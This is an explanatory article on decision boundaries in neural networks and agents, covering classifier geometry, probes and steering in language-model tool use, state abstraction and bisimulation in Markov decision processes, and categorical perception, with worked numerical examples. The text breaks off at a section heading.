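# Decision boundaries in learned representations and their role in goal-directed AI systems

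## What a decision boundary is

A decision boundary is the border between inputs that a system handles one way and inputs that it handles another way. The term comes from work on classifiers, which are programs that assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into two classes, and a digit recogniser sorts images of handwriting into ten. In a neural network, training produces the border, which usually runs through a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions and is therefore hard to inspect.

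AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by choosing actions, also have decision boundaries, which separate the situations where they take one action from those where they take another. Suppose an agent deletes temporary files freely but asks permission before it deletes a customer's records. If a record falls on the temporary-file side of the boundary, the agent will delete it without asking, however good it is at everything else.

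### Inputs, scores and ties

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input. In a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel. The input space is the space of all possible inputs, with one axis for each number, so an image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space of 784 dimensions.

The network passes this list through a series of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) names the rectified linear unit, max(0, u), as the most common function today. It leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A layer's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes from that input. The last step, the readout, turns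 the final representation into one score per option, and the network picks the option with the highest score.

A decision region is the set of all inputs that receive the same decision. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest-scoring options tie and a small step can change the decision. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) instead places an input on the boundary if inputs with different decisions lie arbitrarily close to it. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) defines the boundary between each pair of classes in much the same way. Checking for ties and checking nearby inputs give different results only in unusual cases, such as when one score rises to meet another and then falls back without overtaking it. No small step changes the decision there, so the point is not on the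 boundary.

Suppose a representation has two numbers, a and b, and the readout scores "accept" as 2a + b and "reject" as a + 3b. At the point (3, 1), "accept" scores 7 and "reject" scores 6, so the output is "accept". The scores tie where 2a + b = a + 3b, which simplifies to a = 2b, a straight line through the origin.

The point (3, 1) is 1/√5, or about 0.45, from that line. The gap between the scores is a − 2b, which equals 1 at this point and shrinks fastest in the direction (−1, 2), by √5 for each unit of distance. Moving in that direction reaches the line at (2.8, 1.4), where both options score 7. Changing only one coordinate takes a longer step, either lowering a by 1 or raising b by 0.5.

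An input's margin is the distance from it, or from its representation, to the nearest boundary. Some papers, including *Neural Expansion* (2026), instead use "margin" for the gap between the scores. Doubling every weight in the readout would double the gap at (3, 1) from 1 to 2, but it would not change the line a = 2b or the distance to it. A network can therefore appear more confident even though no input is further from the boundary.

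With more than two options, a tie is part of the decision boundary only if it is a tie for the highest score. For example, a third option, "ask a person", might have a constant score of 5. Accept and reject both score 5b along the line a = 2b, so the third option beats them both wherever b is below 1. The border between accept and reject now begins at (2, 1), where all three regions meet. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) excludes such lower-ranking ties from what it calls the active boundary.

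### How a straight boundary changes shape

The readout in most classifiers only multiplies and adds. *Decision Potential Surface* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this makes the boundary between any two options flat in the space of representations. The boundary is a straight line if the representation has two numbers and a plane if it has three. But the layers before the readout are not linear, so the same boundary can have quite a different shape in the input space.

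One example is a network that takes a single number x and has two hidden units (units in a layer between input and readout), which compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The network classifies x as "far" if the two outputs add up to more than 1 and "near" if they add up to less.

| Input x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | far |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | tie |
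| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | near |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | tie |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | far |

In a plot of the two hidden units against each other, the boundary is a single straight line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). Positive inputs lie on one axis and negative inputs on the other. The line crosses each axis once, so the boundary in the input space consists of two points, x = −1 and x = 1. The inputs −2 and 2 are in the same decision region, but 0, which lies halfway between them, is not.

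Margins also differ between the input space and the representation space, so a distance measured in one can't be read as a distance in the other. The input 2 is 1 away from the nearest cut point, but its representation, (2, 0), is only 1/√2, about 0.71, from the line. The nearest point on the line is (1.5, −0.5), which no input produces because neither unit outputs negative numbers.

Together, the two hidden units compute the absolute value of x, which folds the number line at zero. *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) builds on this fold. With two inputs and two hidden units for each, a layer maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, so any line a later layer draws in that quadrant reappears in all four. A second layer of the same kind raises the number of regions to 16. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) extends the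 construction to finer grids and shows that N rectified units can divide the input space into at most 2^N pieces on which the network is linear. Within each piece the boundary is flat, and it can bend only where some unit switches on or off.

Layers can also build regions by combining simpler ones, as van den Berg (2016) explains in *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks*. Each unit in the first layer splits the input space in two along a flat cut, and later units act like logical operators on the halves. Suppose two units each output +1 on one side of their cut and −1 on the other. A later unit that adds their outputs and subtracts 1.5 gives a positive result only where both are +1. If it adds 1.5 instead, the result is positive wherever at least one of them is +1. Repeated over many layers, these operations can produce very complex regions. Paiton, Schultheiss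 and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting shapes in image classifiers, and they write in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* that boundaries describe a classifier entirely. Boundaries do determine every decision, given a label for each region, but they leave out how confident the network is between them.

### How training places the boundary

Training adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples. A common choice is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 90%, 0.7 when it is 50%, and 2.3 when it is 10%. An example on the wrong side of a boundary therefore adds a lot to the loss, and training tends to shift the boundary until the example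 is on the correct side and some distance from it.

However, the loss depends only on the training examples. Where the boundary runs between and beyond them depends on the network's design and the details of training. An out-of-distribution input, meaning one of a kind not in the training data, still lands in some region and receives a decision. If the near/far network above had trained only on inputs between −3 and 3, it would classify the input 1,000 as "far" with a very large margin, so a large margin doesn't show that the network trained on anything similar. Whether "far" is the right answer depends on what the label stood for in the training data.

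Another problem can occur close to familiar inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, by deliberate search, so that the system's decision changes although a person's would not. Burfitt and colleagues describe it geometrically as a nearby point on the other side of the boundary. One quick search method computes whether lightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it. Training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, called adversarial training, pushes boundaries further from the training inputs.

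### Policies as divisions of situations

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. It divides situations into decision regions by action, just as a classifier divides inputs by label. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 19 degrees has a policy with one boundary, at 19, while a chess program's policy has a vast number of boundaries. An agent's state abstraction groups together situations that the agent does not distinguish. Decision regions can be coarser than these groups, because the agent may still need to distinguish two situations that call for the same action now.

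Language models also have decision boundaries. A language model writes its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it scores every token in its vocabulary. When the model has access to a calculator or a search engine, its first few tokens often determine whether it answers, refuses, or calls the tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure the choice to call a tool by dividing the probability of the token that opens a tool call by the sum of that probability and the probability of the most likely alternative token. If the model always picks the top-scoring token, it calls the tool exactly when this ratio exceeds one half, so the boundary is at one half.

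Liang and colleagues extend the idea from the next token to the whole response. They define a language model's decision boundary as the set of prompts for which two complete responses tie as the most probable. For one model with 8 billion parameters, they estimate that there are roughly 10^169,790 possible regions. Most of these distinctions are unimportant, since two refusals that differ by a comma count as different decisions. Researchers who study behaviour therefore usually group responses into a few actions first, and the boundary they find depends on how they group them.

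In language models, text comes in whole tokens, so one prompt cannot change into another by arbitrarily small steps, and an exact tie may never occur among real prompts. Researchers can still find pairs of similar prompts that the model treats differently. Many models in use also choose tokens partly at random. For these models, a boundary is where two behaviors are equally likely, and a model near it may answer a request on one attempt and refuse it on the next.

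### Differences that a network represents but does not act on

A network can represent two inputs differently without the difference affecting its decision. With the scores 2a + b and a + 3b, moving from (3, 1) to (5, 2) raises the scores from 7 and 6 to 12 and 11, but the gap between them stays at 1 because the move is parallel to the boundary. Information encoded along that direction can be read from the representation, but it doesn't affect the choice between accept and reject.

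Researchers have two main tools for telling these cases apart. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a network's representations to test whether they carry a given distinction. The researcher's labels determine where the probe's boundary lies, and the network's own boundary may lie elsewhere. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the representations while the network runs, to see whether its behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to find such a direction, which is to take the difference between the average representation of prompts that the model refuses and that of matched prompts that it answers.

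The study by Cheng and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. They gave four small language models 4,000 arithmetic problems, ten times each, without a calculator. A problem counted as needing the tool if the model got it wrong at least once. They then offered the calculator and recorded whether each model used it. Depending on the model, the action did not match the need on 26.5% to 54.0% of problems. Yet probes could predict the need for the tool from the models' representations reasonably well, and other probes could predict the action. In the late layers, at the last token before the response, the directions of the two probes were nearly at right angles. This is close to the parallel move in the example above, because shifting a representation along the "need" direction would hardly change the output of the "call" probe.

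When the researchers used the probe for need to force or block the tool call, the mismatch for one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 41.6% to 9.4% on problems held out from the probe's training. The model's representations contained usable information about need that its own boundary for calling the tool did not follow.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in six models across 18 kinds of task. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random task that needs the tool above a random task that does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The largest model still made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Sun and colleagues then started each response with a sentence that matched the probe's reading, which cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%. They could adjust the balance between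 fewer tool calls and higher accuracy by moving the probe's threshold.

Part of the mismatch comes from the researchers' standard, which counts needless calculator calls as errors. These calls made up most of Qwen3-8B's errors in arithmetic, and they do no harm to the answer. Llama-3.2-3B's errors were more serious, because it skipped the calculator on 39% of all problems even though it could not solve them reliably. The probes may also detect how hard a problem looks rather than a model's estimate of its own ability. Cheng and colleagues point out that hard arithmetic looks hard on the page, and their probes did worse on factual questions, where difficulty is less visible. Sun and colleagues found that their probes still scored at least 0.83 within each level of difficulty, which weakens this objection but does not remove it.

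More generally, a successful probe is only weak evidence that a model uses the information the probe finds. *Before the Choice* (2026) points out that a deterministic model computes its representations from its input, so they hold no information that the input lacks. A probe can only show how accessible that information has become. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports a direct test in which removing the part of the representations that carried information about correctness changed only 1.5% of predictions, or 5.5% on problems that most of the models solved.

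*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) followed six sizes of one model family through training. Probes could read the target distinctions almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. But steering along the same directions had no clear effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model size and training stage, and four of the other five effects went the wrong way. This shows that a good direction for reading can be a poor one for steering. However, this is a single preprint, and it used the mildest form of steering, one addition at one layer, so stronger interventions might well have worked.

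Successful steering is better evidence that a distinction governs behaviour, but it doesn't show conclusively how. Barez and colleagues warn that an added direction can disturb several features at once, or produce the desired behaviour by a route the network does not normally use. Steering may also fail on a different task or kind of input.

### Kinds of evidence about boundaries

Researchers can measure an image classifier's boundaries fairly directly by computing how far an image must change before the classifier labels it differently. There is no such simple measure of distance between requests to a language model, so work on language models relies more on probes, steering and retraining. Researchers test the worst case by searching for adversarial examples. A successful search proves that a boundary lies close to an input, but a search may fail simply because it was weak.

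Other studies test whether a boundary is in the right place. Comparisons with people show where learned categories differ from human ones, and tests on unfamiliar data show on which side of a boundary new kinds of input fall. In experiments with agents, designers can make two goals coincide during training and then separate them to reveal which distinction the agent learned. Incident reports describe what deployed systems did outside experiments. They provide the most realistic but least controlled evidence, and investigators have to infer the boundary's position afterwards.

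## Why a goal requires treating some situations as the same

No two situations an agent meets are exactly alike. A delivery robot that comes to the same road crossing every morning finds different clouds, parked cars and pedestrians. To use what it learned yesterday, it has to treat today's crossing as the same kind of situation, and its goal determines which differences it can safely ignore.

Without grouping situations, an agent soon has too little experience and memory. Suppose the robot's camera reports the colour of the traffic light and 20 other yes-or-no details, such as whether the nearest wall is blue. That makes 2^21 possible situations, or about 2.1 million. At one decision per second, the robot would need more than three weeks to meet each of them once. If only the light matters, there are two situations, and the robot will have met both many times within a few minutes. Abel (*A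 Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, 2020) adds that thinking takes time, and that reacting to every detail of a long history of observations would take an unmanageable amount of computation. This argument applies only to limited agents, since one with unlimited time, memory and experience could keep every situation separate and lose nothing.

### The crossing as a decision process

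The standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, the probabilities of moving to each possible next state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the reward and the next state depend only on the current state and action. The discount makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 9 if it comes one step later and 8.1 if it comes two steps later. The agent's goal is to maximise the expected total of its discounted rewards.

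Suppose the robot gets 10 points for crossing on green, −20 for crossing on red and 4 for waiting on either red or green. Suppose also that each decision leads to another crossing, where the light is equally likely to be red or green no matter what the robot did before.

The optimal action value, written Q*(s, a), is the expected discounted total if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible from the next step on:

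Q*(s, a) = reward for a in s + γ × expected value of the best action in the next state

A robot that crosses on green and waits on red earns 7 points per decision on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, an endless series of such decisions is worth 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70 points, or 0.9 × 70 = 63 if it starts one step from now. Adding 63 to each immediate reward gives the optimal action values.

| Light | Cross | Wait | Best action |
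|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 73 | 67 | Cross |
| Red | 43 | 67 | Wait |

### Groupings that lose nothing

The robot can ignore the colour of the wall because the wall affects neither its rewards nor what happens next. Bisimulation makes this idea exact. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) defines two states as bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states.

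The definition is circular because it refers to the classes it defines, but a simple procedure avoids the problem. It starts with all the states in one group, splits any group whose members differ in their rewards or in their chances of reaching another group, and repeats until no group splits. In the crossing example, green and red states are separated because their rewards for crossing differ. States that differ only in wall colour, blue or grey, have the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each group, so the procedure stops at two groups.

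A coarser rule merges states whenever their optimal action values match, even if different sequences of rewards produce those values. Suppose a robot's job ends once it has crossed the road at either of two crossings. The first takes one step and gives a reward of 9. The second has a traffic island in the middle, so it takes two steps and gives a reward of 0 on the first and 10 on the second, which is also worth 9 with a discount factor of 0.9. If waiting has the same value at both crossings, the robot can treat them as the same without making worse choices. Bisimulation distinguishes them because their immediate rewards differ, and a robot that needed to predict when its reward would arrive would also have to distinguish them.

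Going further and merging all states that have the same best action can lead the robot to make a worse choice earlier on. Suppose it comes to a fork in the road, and each branch leads to a green light where crossing ends the job. Crossing gives a reward of 10 on the left branch and 6 on the right, and waiting would be worth 4 on either, so the best action at both lights is to cross. Going left subtracts 1 point because the road is longer. Left is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, and right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. But a robot that has merged the two lights gives both their average value of 8, so it calculates that left is worth 6.2 and right 7.2, and it turns right.

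Abel sets out five kinds of grouping, from finest to coarsest, that Li, Walsh and Littman defined in 2006. The finest requires situations in a group to have the same rewards and the same next-group probabilities, as bisimulation does. The second requires equal action values under every policy, the third equal optimal action values, the fourth the same best action with the same value, and the fifth only the same best action. An agent that plans with any of the first four still finds an optimal policy, but with the fifth it may not. At the fork, the best policy (go left, then cross) is still possible after the merger because it uses the same action at both lights, but the robot can't find it from the averaged values. Abel points out that an agent can learn a good policy only if its grouping can express that policy, but that this doesn't ensure the agent will learn it.

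### What it costs to merge red with green

If the robot's camera can't tell red from green, the robot has to choose one action for both. When the colours are equally likely, crossing earns an average of (10 − 20)/2 = −5, so the robot should always wait, which earns 4. A robot that can tell the colours apart earns an average of 7, so treating them as the same loses an average of 3 points per decision.

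When the light is green 90% of the time, the best single action changes to crossing now, which has an average reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, more than waiting. A robot that sees the light averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, so the merger lowers the average reward by 2.4. The loss from ignoring a difference therefore depends on how common each case is as well as on the rewards.

| Probability of green | Average if the robot sees the light | Best single action | Average if it does not | Cost of merging |
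|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | Wait | 4 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8.8 | Tie | 4 | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 9.4 | Cross | 7 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 10 | Cross | 10 | 0 |

The same calculation applies to a robot that sees the light imperfectly, for example through glare, and can only assign a probability p to green. Crossing earns an average of 10p − 20(1 − p) points, or 30p − 20. This exceeds the 4 points for not crossing only if p is above 0.8, so the robot's decision boundary is at p = 0.8, where the two options tie. Information about the light is also most valuable there, because merging the two cases loses the most points at that probability, 4.8 on average.

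If crossing on red loses the robot 200 points instead of 20, crossing is worth 210p − 200, and the boundary moves to p = 204/210, or about 0.97. A robot that is 90% sure of a green light should cross under the first set of rewards and wait under the second, even though its camera and its estimate of the light are the same in both cases.

Judging a system's decision boundary requires knowing its rewards as well as what it perceives. Two robots with identical cameras and identical estimates can behave differently at the same light, and each can be right given its own rewards.

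### A bound on the loss from approximate grouping

A tiny difference in reward can break an exact grouping. If crossing beside a blue wall earned 9.999 points instead of 10, blue-wall and grey-wall states would no longer be bisimilar, and the robot would have to keep them apart. Ferns and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. For each action, they take the difference in reward between two states and add a discounted measure of how far apart the likely next states are. The distance is the largest of these totals over all actions, and it is zero exactly when the states are bisimilar. At the crossing, the next states are equally likely whatever happens, so only rewards affect the distance. It is 30 between green and red, but only 0.001 between blue and grey walls in the 9.999-point example.

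Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2016), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, calculated how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only nearly alike. They scale all rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and let the agent merge two states if their optimal action values differ by at most ε for every action. The agent then plans with the merged states and uses the resulting policy in the original environment. From any starting state, its total discounted reward falls short of the optimum by at most

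2ε/(1 − γ)²

The proof has three steps. First, the action values the agent computes after merging are within ε/(1 − γ) of the true ones, because small errors add up over future steps. Second, the agent may overrate the action it picks by that much and underrate the best action by the same amount, so a single choice can be worse than the best one by 2ε/(1 − γ). Third, it may make such a choice at every step, which multiplies the loss by another 1/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.9, these three quantities are 10ε, 20ε and 200ε.

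The highest possible total at this discount is 10, which an agent gets by earning 1 at every step. An ε of 0.001 therefore guarantees a loss of no more than 0.2, or 2% of the maximum. An ε of 0.01 allows a loss of up to 2. At 0.05 the bound reaches 10 and is no longer informative, since no policy can lose more than that.

Actual losses can be far smaller than the bound, which describes the worst case. Suppose crossing on green beside a blue wall earns 9.7 points instead of 10. The robot's rewards span 30 points, so the 0.3-point difference scales to an ε of 0.01. The bound on the loss is then 2, but merging the wall colours loses no reward because crossing on green is best beside either wall. Merging red with green has an ε of 1, which gives a useless bound of 200. The actual loss is 1.1 if the robot starts at a green light and 0.9 if it starts at a red one.

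Abel and colleagues also derived a bound for states with similar rewards and similar next-state probabilities, which an agent can estimate without first solving the whole problem. This bound is much weaker. With 100 states and a discount factor of 0.9, it is about 180,000ε, so it is informative only when ε is below roughly 0.00006.

Abel and colleagues tested groupings by action value in five small simulated environments with a discount of 0.95. One was a grid 10 squares high and 4 wide, where the agent earned rewards only at the top. Every square in a row had the same action values, so exact grouping reduced 40 states to 10 without losing any reward. Another environment had 100 states with random connections. No two states matched exactly, so exact grouping merged none of them, but approximate grouping reduced the number of states with a gradual loss of reward. A simulated taxi lost no reward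 up to an ε of about 0.025 and then did much worse. Abel and colleagues attribute the drop to the task, since a taxi that can no longer make one essential distinction never delivers its passenger and earns nothing. At this discount, 0.025 happens to be the value at which the theorem's bound on lost reward reaches the maximum possible loss, so the taxi lost nothing even at values of ε where the bound allowed it to lose almost all its reward.

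A rule that merges "nearly alike" states also may not determine which groups to form. Suppose three states have values of 5.0, 5.2 and 5.4, and the agent may merge states whose values differ by up to 0.3. The middle state can join either neighbour, but the outer two can't join each other. One solution in Abel's survey is to round every value up to the next multiple of some step. With steps of 0.3, this groups 5.2 with 5.4 and leaves 5.0 alone, even though 5.2 is equally close to 5.0 and 5.4. Any division of a continuous range into separate groups will split some cases that are almost the same.

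### Goals that define the groups

In the theory so far, someone first lists the states and then assigns rewards to them. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose in *Goals and the Structure of Experience* that the goal comes first and creates the states. A person standing at the kerb of a busy road needs to notice the pedestrian signal if they want to cross, but if they want a taxi, they need to notice which vehicles are taxis and whether they are free. No single list of states for the street serves both purposes equally well.

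They define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that tie in the ranking form what they call a telic state, from the Greek *telos*, an end or purpose. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all routes there belong to one telic state. If the person also wants coffee on the way, that state splits into routes that pass the café and routes that don't. The goal doesn't have to be a sum of rewards, which is an advantage if rewards can't express every goal, as some theoretical work they cite suggests.

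An earlier paper, *Learning telic-controllable state representations* (Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin, 2024), gives the mathematics and works through a simulated example. An agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a right-hand region while avoiding a left-hand one. It can adjust the average size and the spread of its steps. It compares policies by the probability of finishing in the right-hand region minus the probability of finishing in the left-hand one, and ignores the difference if it is smaller than 0.1 in either direction. The goal therefore divides policies into three groups: those that favour the right, those that favour the left, and those that favour neither.

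The agent can also change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the experimenters moved the right-hand region further away, the agent could not reach any policy that favoured it in one step. Their algorithm then added a group between the agent's current policy and the target, so that the agent could get there in two steps. Here the finer division helped in a different way than at the crossing, by giving the agent an intermediate aim that it could reach.

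Telic states group outcomes, not the situations in which an agent has to choose, so they do not replace the earlier groupings. All safe crossings might form one telic state, but the robot still has to see the light to cross safely. A goal also divides outcomes into groups by definition, so the mathematics is not evidence that any animal or machine represents the world this way.

### How fine the division should be

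Telling situations apart takes memory and computation, so an agent may do best to ignore some differences that matter only slightly. Rate-distortion theory, which engineers developed to study data compression, gives a way to weigh the rate, which is the number of bits of information a compressed description keeps, against the distortion, which is the error that compression introduces. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies this to agents by minimising the information kept about states and actions plus β times the distortion. A larger β favours finer groups. The distortion measure compares rewards and likely next states, as in the work of Ferns and colleagues.

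The crossing is a simplified example of the trade-off, with lost points as the distortion. If red and green are equally likely, tracking the light takes 1 bit per decision and gains 3 points. If green has probability 0.9, the light is more predictable, so tracking it takes only about 0.47 bits on average and gains 2.4 points. Suppose each bit carries a penalty of 4 points, and the robot must either track the light fully or ignore it. It should ignore the light in the first case, where the penalty is 4 points and the gain is 3, and track it in the second, where the penalty is about 1.9 points and the gain is 2.4. Tracking the wall colour gains no points, so the robot should ignore it whenever bits carry any penalty.

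Rosas also asks when a learning agent should refine its groups. He proves that the error in its value estimates is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the sum of the learning error, which measures how far the agent is from solving the simplified problem, and the abstraction error, which comes from the simplification itself. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a learning error of 0.5 and an abstraction error of 0.1, the bound is 6. More practice with the same groups can lower the bound to 1 but no further. He therefore recommends starting with coarse groups and refining them once the learning error has fallen to the size of the abstraction error.

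He tried the rule on three small standard tasks, which involved walking between four rooms, driving a taxi, and fetching a key to open a door. Exact state bisimulation merged no states in any of them. A more flexible exact method, which can also match different actions that play the same role, kept 95%, 33% and 20% of the state-action pairs. The adaptive method reached optimal performance while keeping the equivalent of 32%, 16% and 13%. It could compress further because it allowed errors in value that didn't change the best policy. In the taxi task, most of the reduction came from actions, since picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in certain places.

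These tasks were small enough to list every state. The method also needs a way to estimate how different two states are. Rosas leaves open whether AI systems or infants follow anything like his rule as they learn.

### Divisions as part of what an agent values

The formal work treats grouping as a tool that serves a goal. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that the way people and other limited agents divide possibilities is also part of what they value. Her main example is Masha, an atheist who grew up in a religious Jewish household. Masha no longer believes in the rule that separates meat from dairy, yet when she plans a meal she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than, say, "spicy or mild?", and this affects what she eats. On Aronowitz's view, Masha still partly values what she has given up.

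Aronowitz's opponent holds that values lie only in an agent's rewards, and that the distinctions it draws merely reflect them. Aronowitz accepts this for some designed agents. Three robots in a hedge maze might have different jobs, with one trimming the hedges, one finding the exit and one clearing the paths. An engineer could work out the best distinctions for each robot from its reward, its surroundings and its computing demands. The trimmer needs to know the height of the hedges, while the robot looking for the exit needs only a floor plan. An observer could guess each robot's job from its distinctions, but these would add no values beyond those in its reward.

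Aronowitz argues that people are different because their divisions have other sources. Psychologists find that physical surroundings, surprise and language all affect how people split a stream of activity into separate events. In one experiment she cites, French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event when a moving person changed direction, in line with how the two languages describe motion. Nobody could derive divisions like these from a person's current rewards, though they are not random, and Aronowitz concludes that they make a contribution of their own. A limited agent might work this way, she adds, because rebuilding its divisions after every change of mind would take a lot of effort, which would be wasted if its values later changed back.

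The disagreement affects the advice we would give. Hamza cares about birds and is choosing windows for his flat. He sorts them into single-glazed and double-glazed, although he knows the coating matters much more to birds. If values lie only in rewards, Hamza has the right values and a poor way of sorting windows, and he should fix the sorting. If he regularly overlooks the distinctions that matter to birds, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent, and he could resolve the ambivalence by changing either his sorting or his stated concern.

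Many readers will think that Hamza simply made a mistake, and the example doesn't rule that out. Aronowitz says of a similar case that she is unsure whether her verdict is intuitive. She also knows of no study that directly tests whether people's past values persist in how they divide possibilities, so Masha's case rests on more general findings about memory. The argument is strongest where the divisions don't come from the current goal and are slow to change. Both conditions could also hold for a neural network that learns its distinctions from one dataset before its developers train it towards a particular goal.

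Aronowitz limits her claim to agents that are not ideal, and two classic theories of rational choice show why. In Richard Jeffrey's theory, the value of an option doesn't depend on how the agent divides the possibilities, because the value of a broad possibility is the probability-weighted average of the values of the finer ones inside it. If green has probability 0.9, crossing is worth 7 whether the robot considers two cases (green and red) or four (each light with each wall colour). An ideal agent of this kind can redraw its divisions without changing what it prefers. Merging red with green still has a drawback, because a robot that cannot see the light can't match its action to it.

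Leonard Savage's theory lacks this property. It gives each state of the world a probability that doesn't depend on the action, so a poor choice of states can distort the result. If the robot divides the future into "a car hits me" and "no car hits me" and gives each a fixed probability, crossing can look better in both cases because it gets the robot to its destination sooner. This leaves out that crossing on red makes an accident more likely. So even an otherwise consistent agent would need to start from a suitable division.

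### From sufficient groupings to learned ones

The guarantees about lost reward assume that the states, rewards and probabilities stay fixed, and the simplest of them also require solving the task first. To build their groups, Abel and colleagues solved each task completely, then merged states with similar action values. An agent that had already solved the task would have little use for the groups. Finding good groups can be hard even with full knowledge of the environment. Abel's survey cites a proof by Even-Dar and Mansour that finding the most compact approximate grouping is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

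The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, and Abel and colleagues leave open which conditions a grouping must meet to keep losses small. At the crossing, a robot that tracks only the light earns 7 points per decision, and so does one that also tracks the wall, or one that has learned all 2.1 million situations separately, so the reward doesn't favour any of them. If every green light in training happened to stand beside a blue wall, and every red one beside a grey wall, a robot that sorted crossings by wall colour alone would earn 7 as well, and its mistake would show only at a crossing where that pairing didn't hold.

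## What theory predicts about representations near a boundary

Reward alone did not determine which distinctions a robot would learn at the crossing. Theory is more definite about classifiers. It predicts that training should make a network's representation change quickly as an input crosses a category boundary and slowly as it moves within a category.

People show a similar pattern, which psychologists call categorical perception. They discriminate more finely between stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than between equally distant stimuli within one category. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, trace the idea to a 1957 experiment in which American English speakers were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba" that differed physically by the same amount. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal found the same pattern in image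 classifiers. As an image changed gradually from one category to another, its representation moved furthest near the boundary, and the effect was stronger in deeper layers.

### Three parts of the loss

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, derive the pattern from cross-entropy loss. They average the loss over every input that could occur, not just a training set, and treat the network as slightly noisy, so the same input produces slightly different representations each time. The average loss then has three parts: the ambiguity of the inputs, the category information that the layers lose, and the error of the readout.

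Suppose two categories are equally likely, and a perfect observer of the input could always be 90% sure of the category. Even this observer would have an average loss of 0.325. If noise in the network blurs the representation so that it supports only 80% confidence, the lowest possible loss rises to 0.500, and the extra 0.175 is information that the layers have lost. If the readout still assigns 90% probability to the likelier category, its overconfidence adds another 0.044, for a total of about 0.54.

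Training can't reduce the ambiguity of the inputs, but it can correct the readout, whose best output is the true probability of each category given the representation. The rest of the loss comes from information about the category that is in the input but missing from the representation. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Before the observer sees anything, the uncertainty about the category is 0.693 in the units of the loss. The input reduces it to 0.325, so the mutual information between input and category is 0.368. Between the blurred representation and category, it is only 0.193. A layer can't add category information that its input lacks, so minimising the loss requires the layers to preserve as much of the input's category information as they can. In this sense, minimising cross-entropy maximises the mutual information between representation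 and category.

### Fisher information

Fisher information helps to work out where noise does the most damage. It measures how strongly a small change in a quantity affects the probabilities of the outcomes that depend on it. Suppose a unit's output rises by 2 for each unit of x, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Its Fisher information about x is the squared ratio of slope to standard deviation, (2/0.5)² = 16. Doubling the slope would quadruple it. High Fisher information means that nearby inputs produce representations that are far apart relative to the noise, which is what "stretched" means here.

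Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal use two versions. The neural Fisher information, F_code, describes how sensitive the representation is to x. The categorical Fisher information, F_cat, describes how sensitive the probabilities of the categories are to x, and it depends only on the data. For a wide layer with a single underlying feature x, they show that

information in the representation ≈ information in x − ½ × average of F_cat/F_code

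The average weights each input by how often it occurs. To lose little information, a network needs a high F_code wherever F_cat is high. Greater sensitivity elsewhere helps little, because an imprecise representation there still indicates the right category.

### Two bell curves

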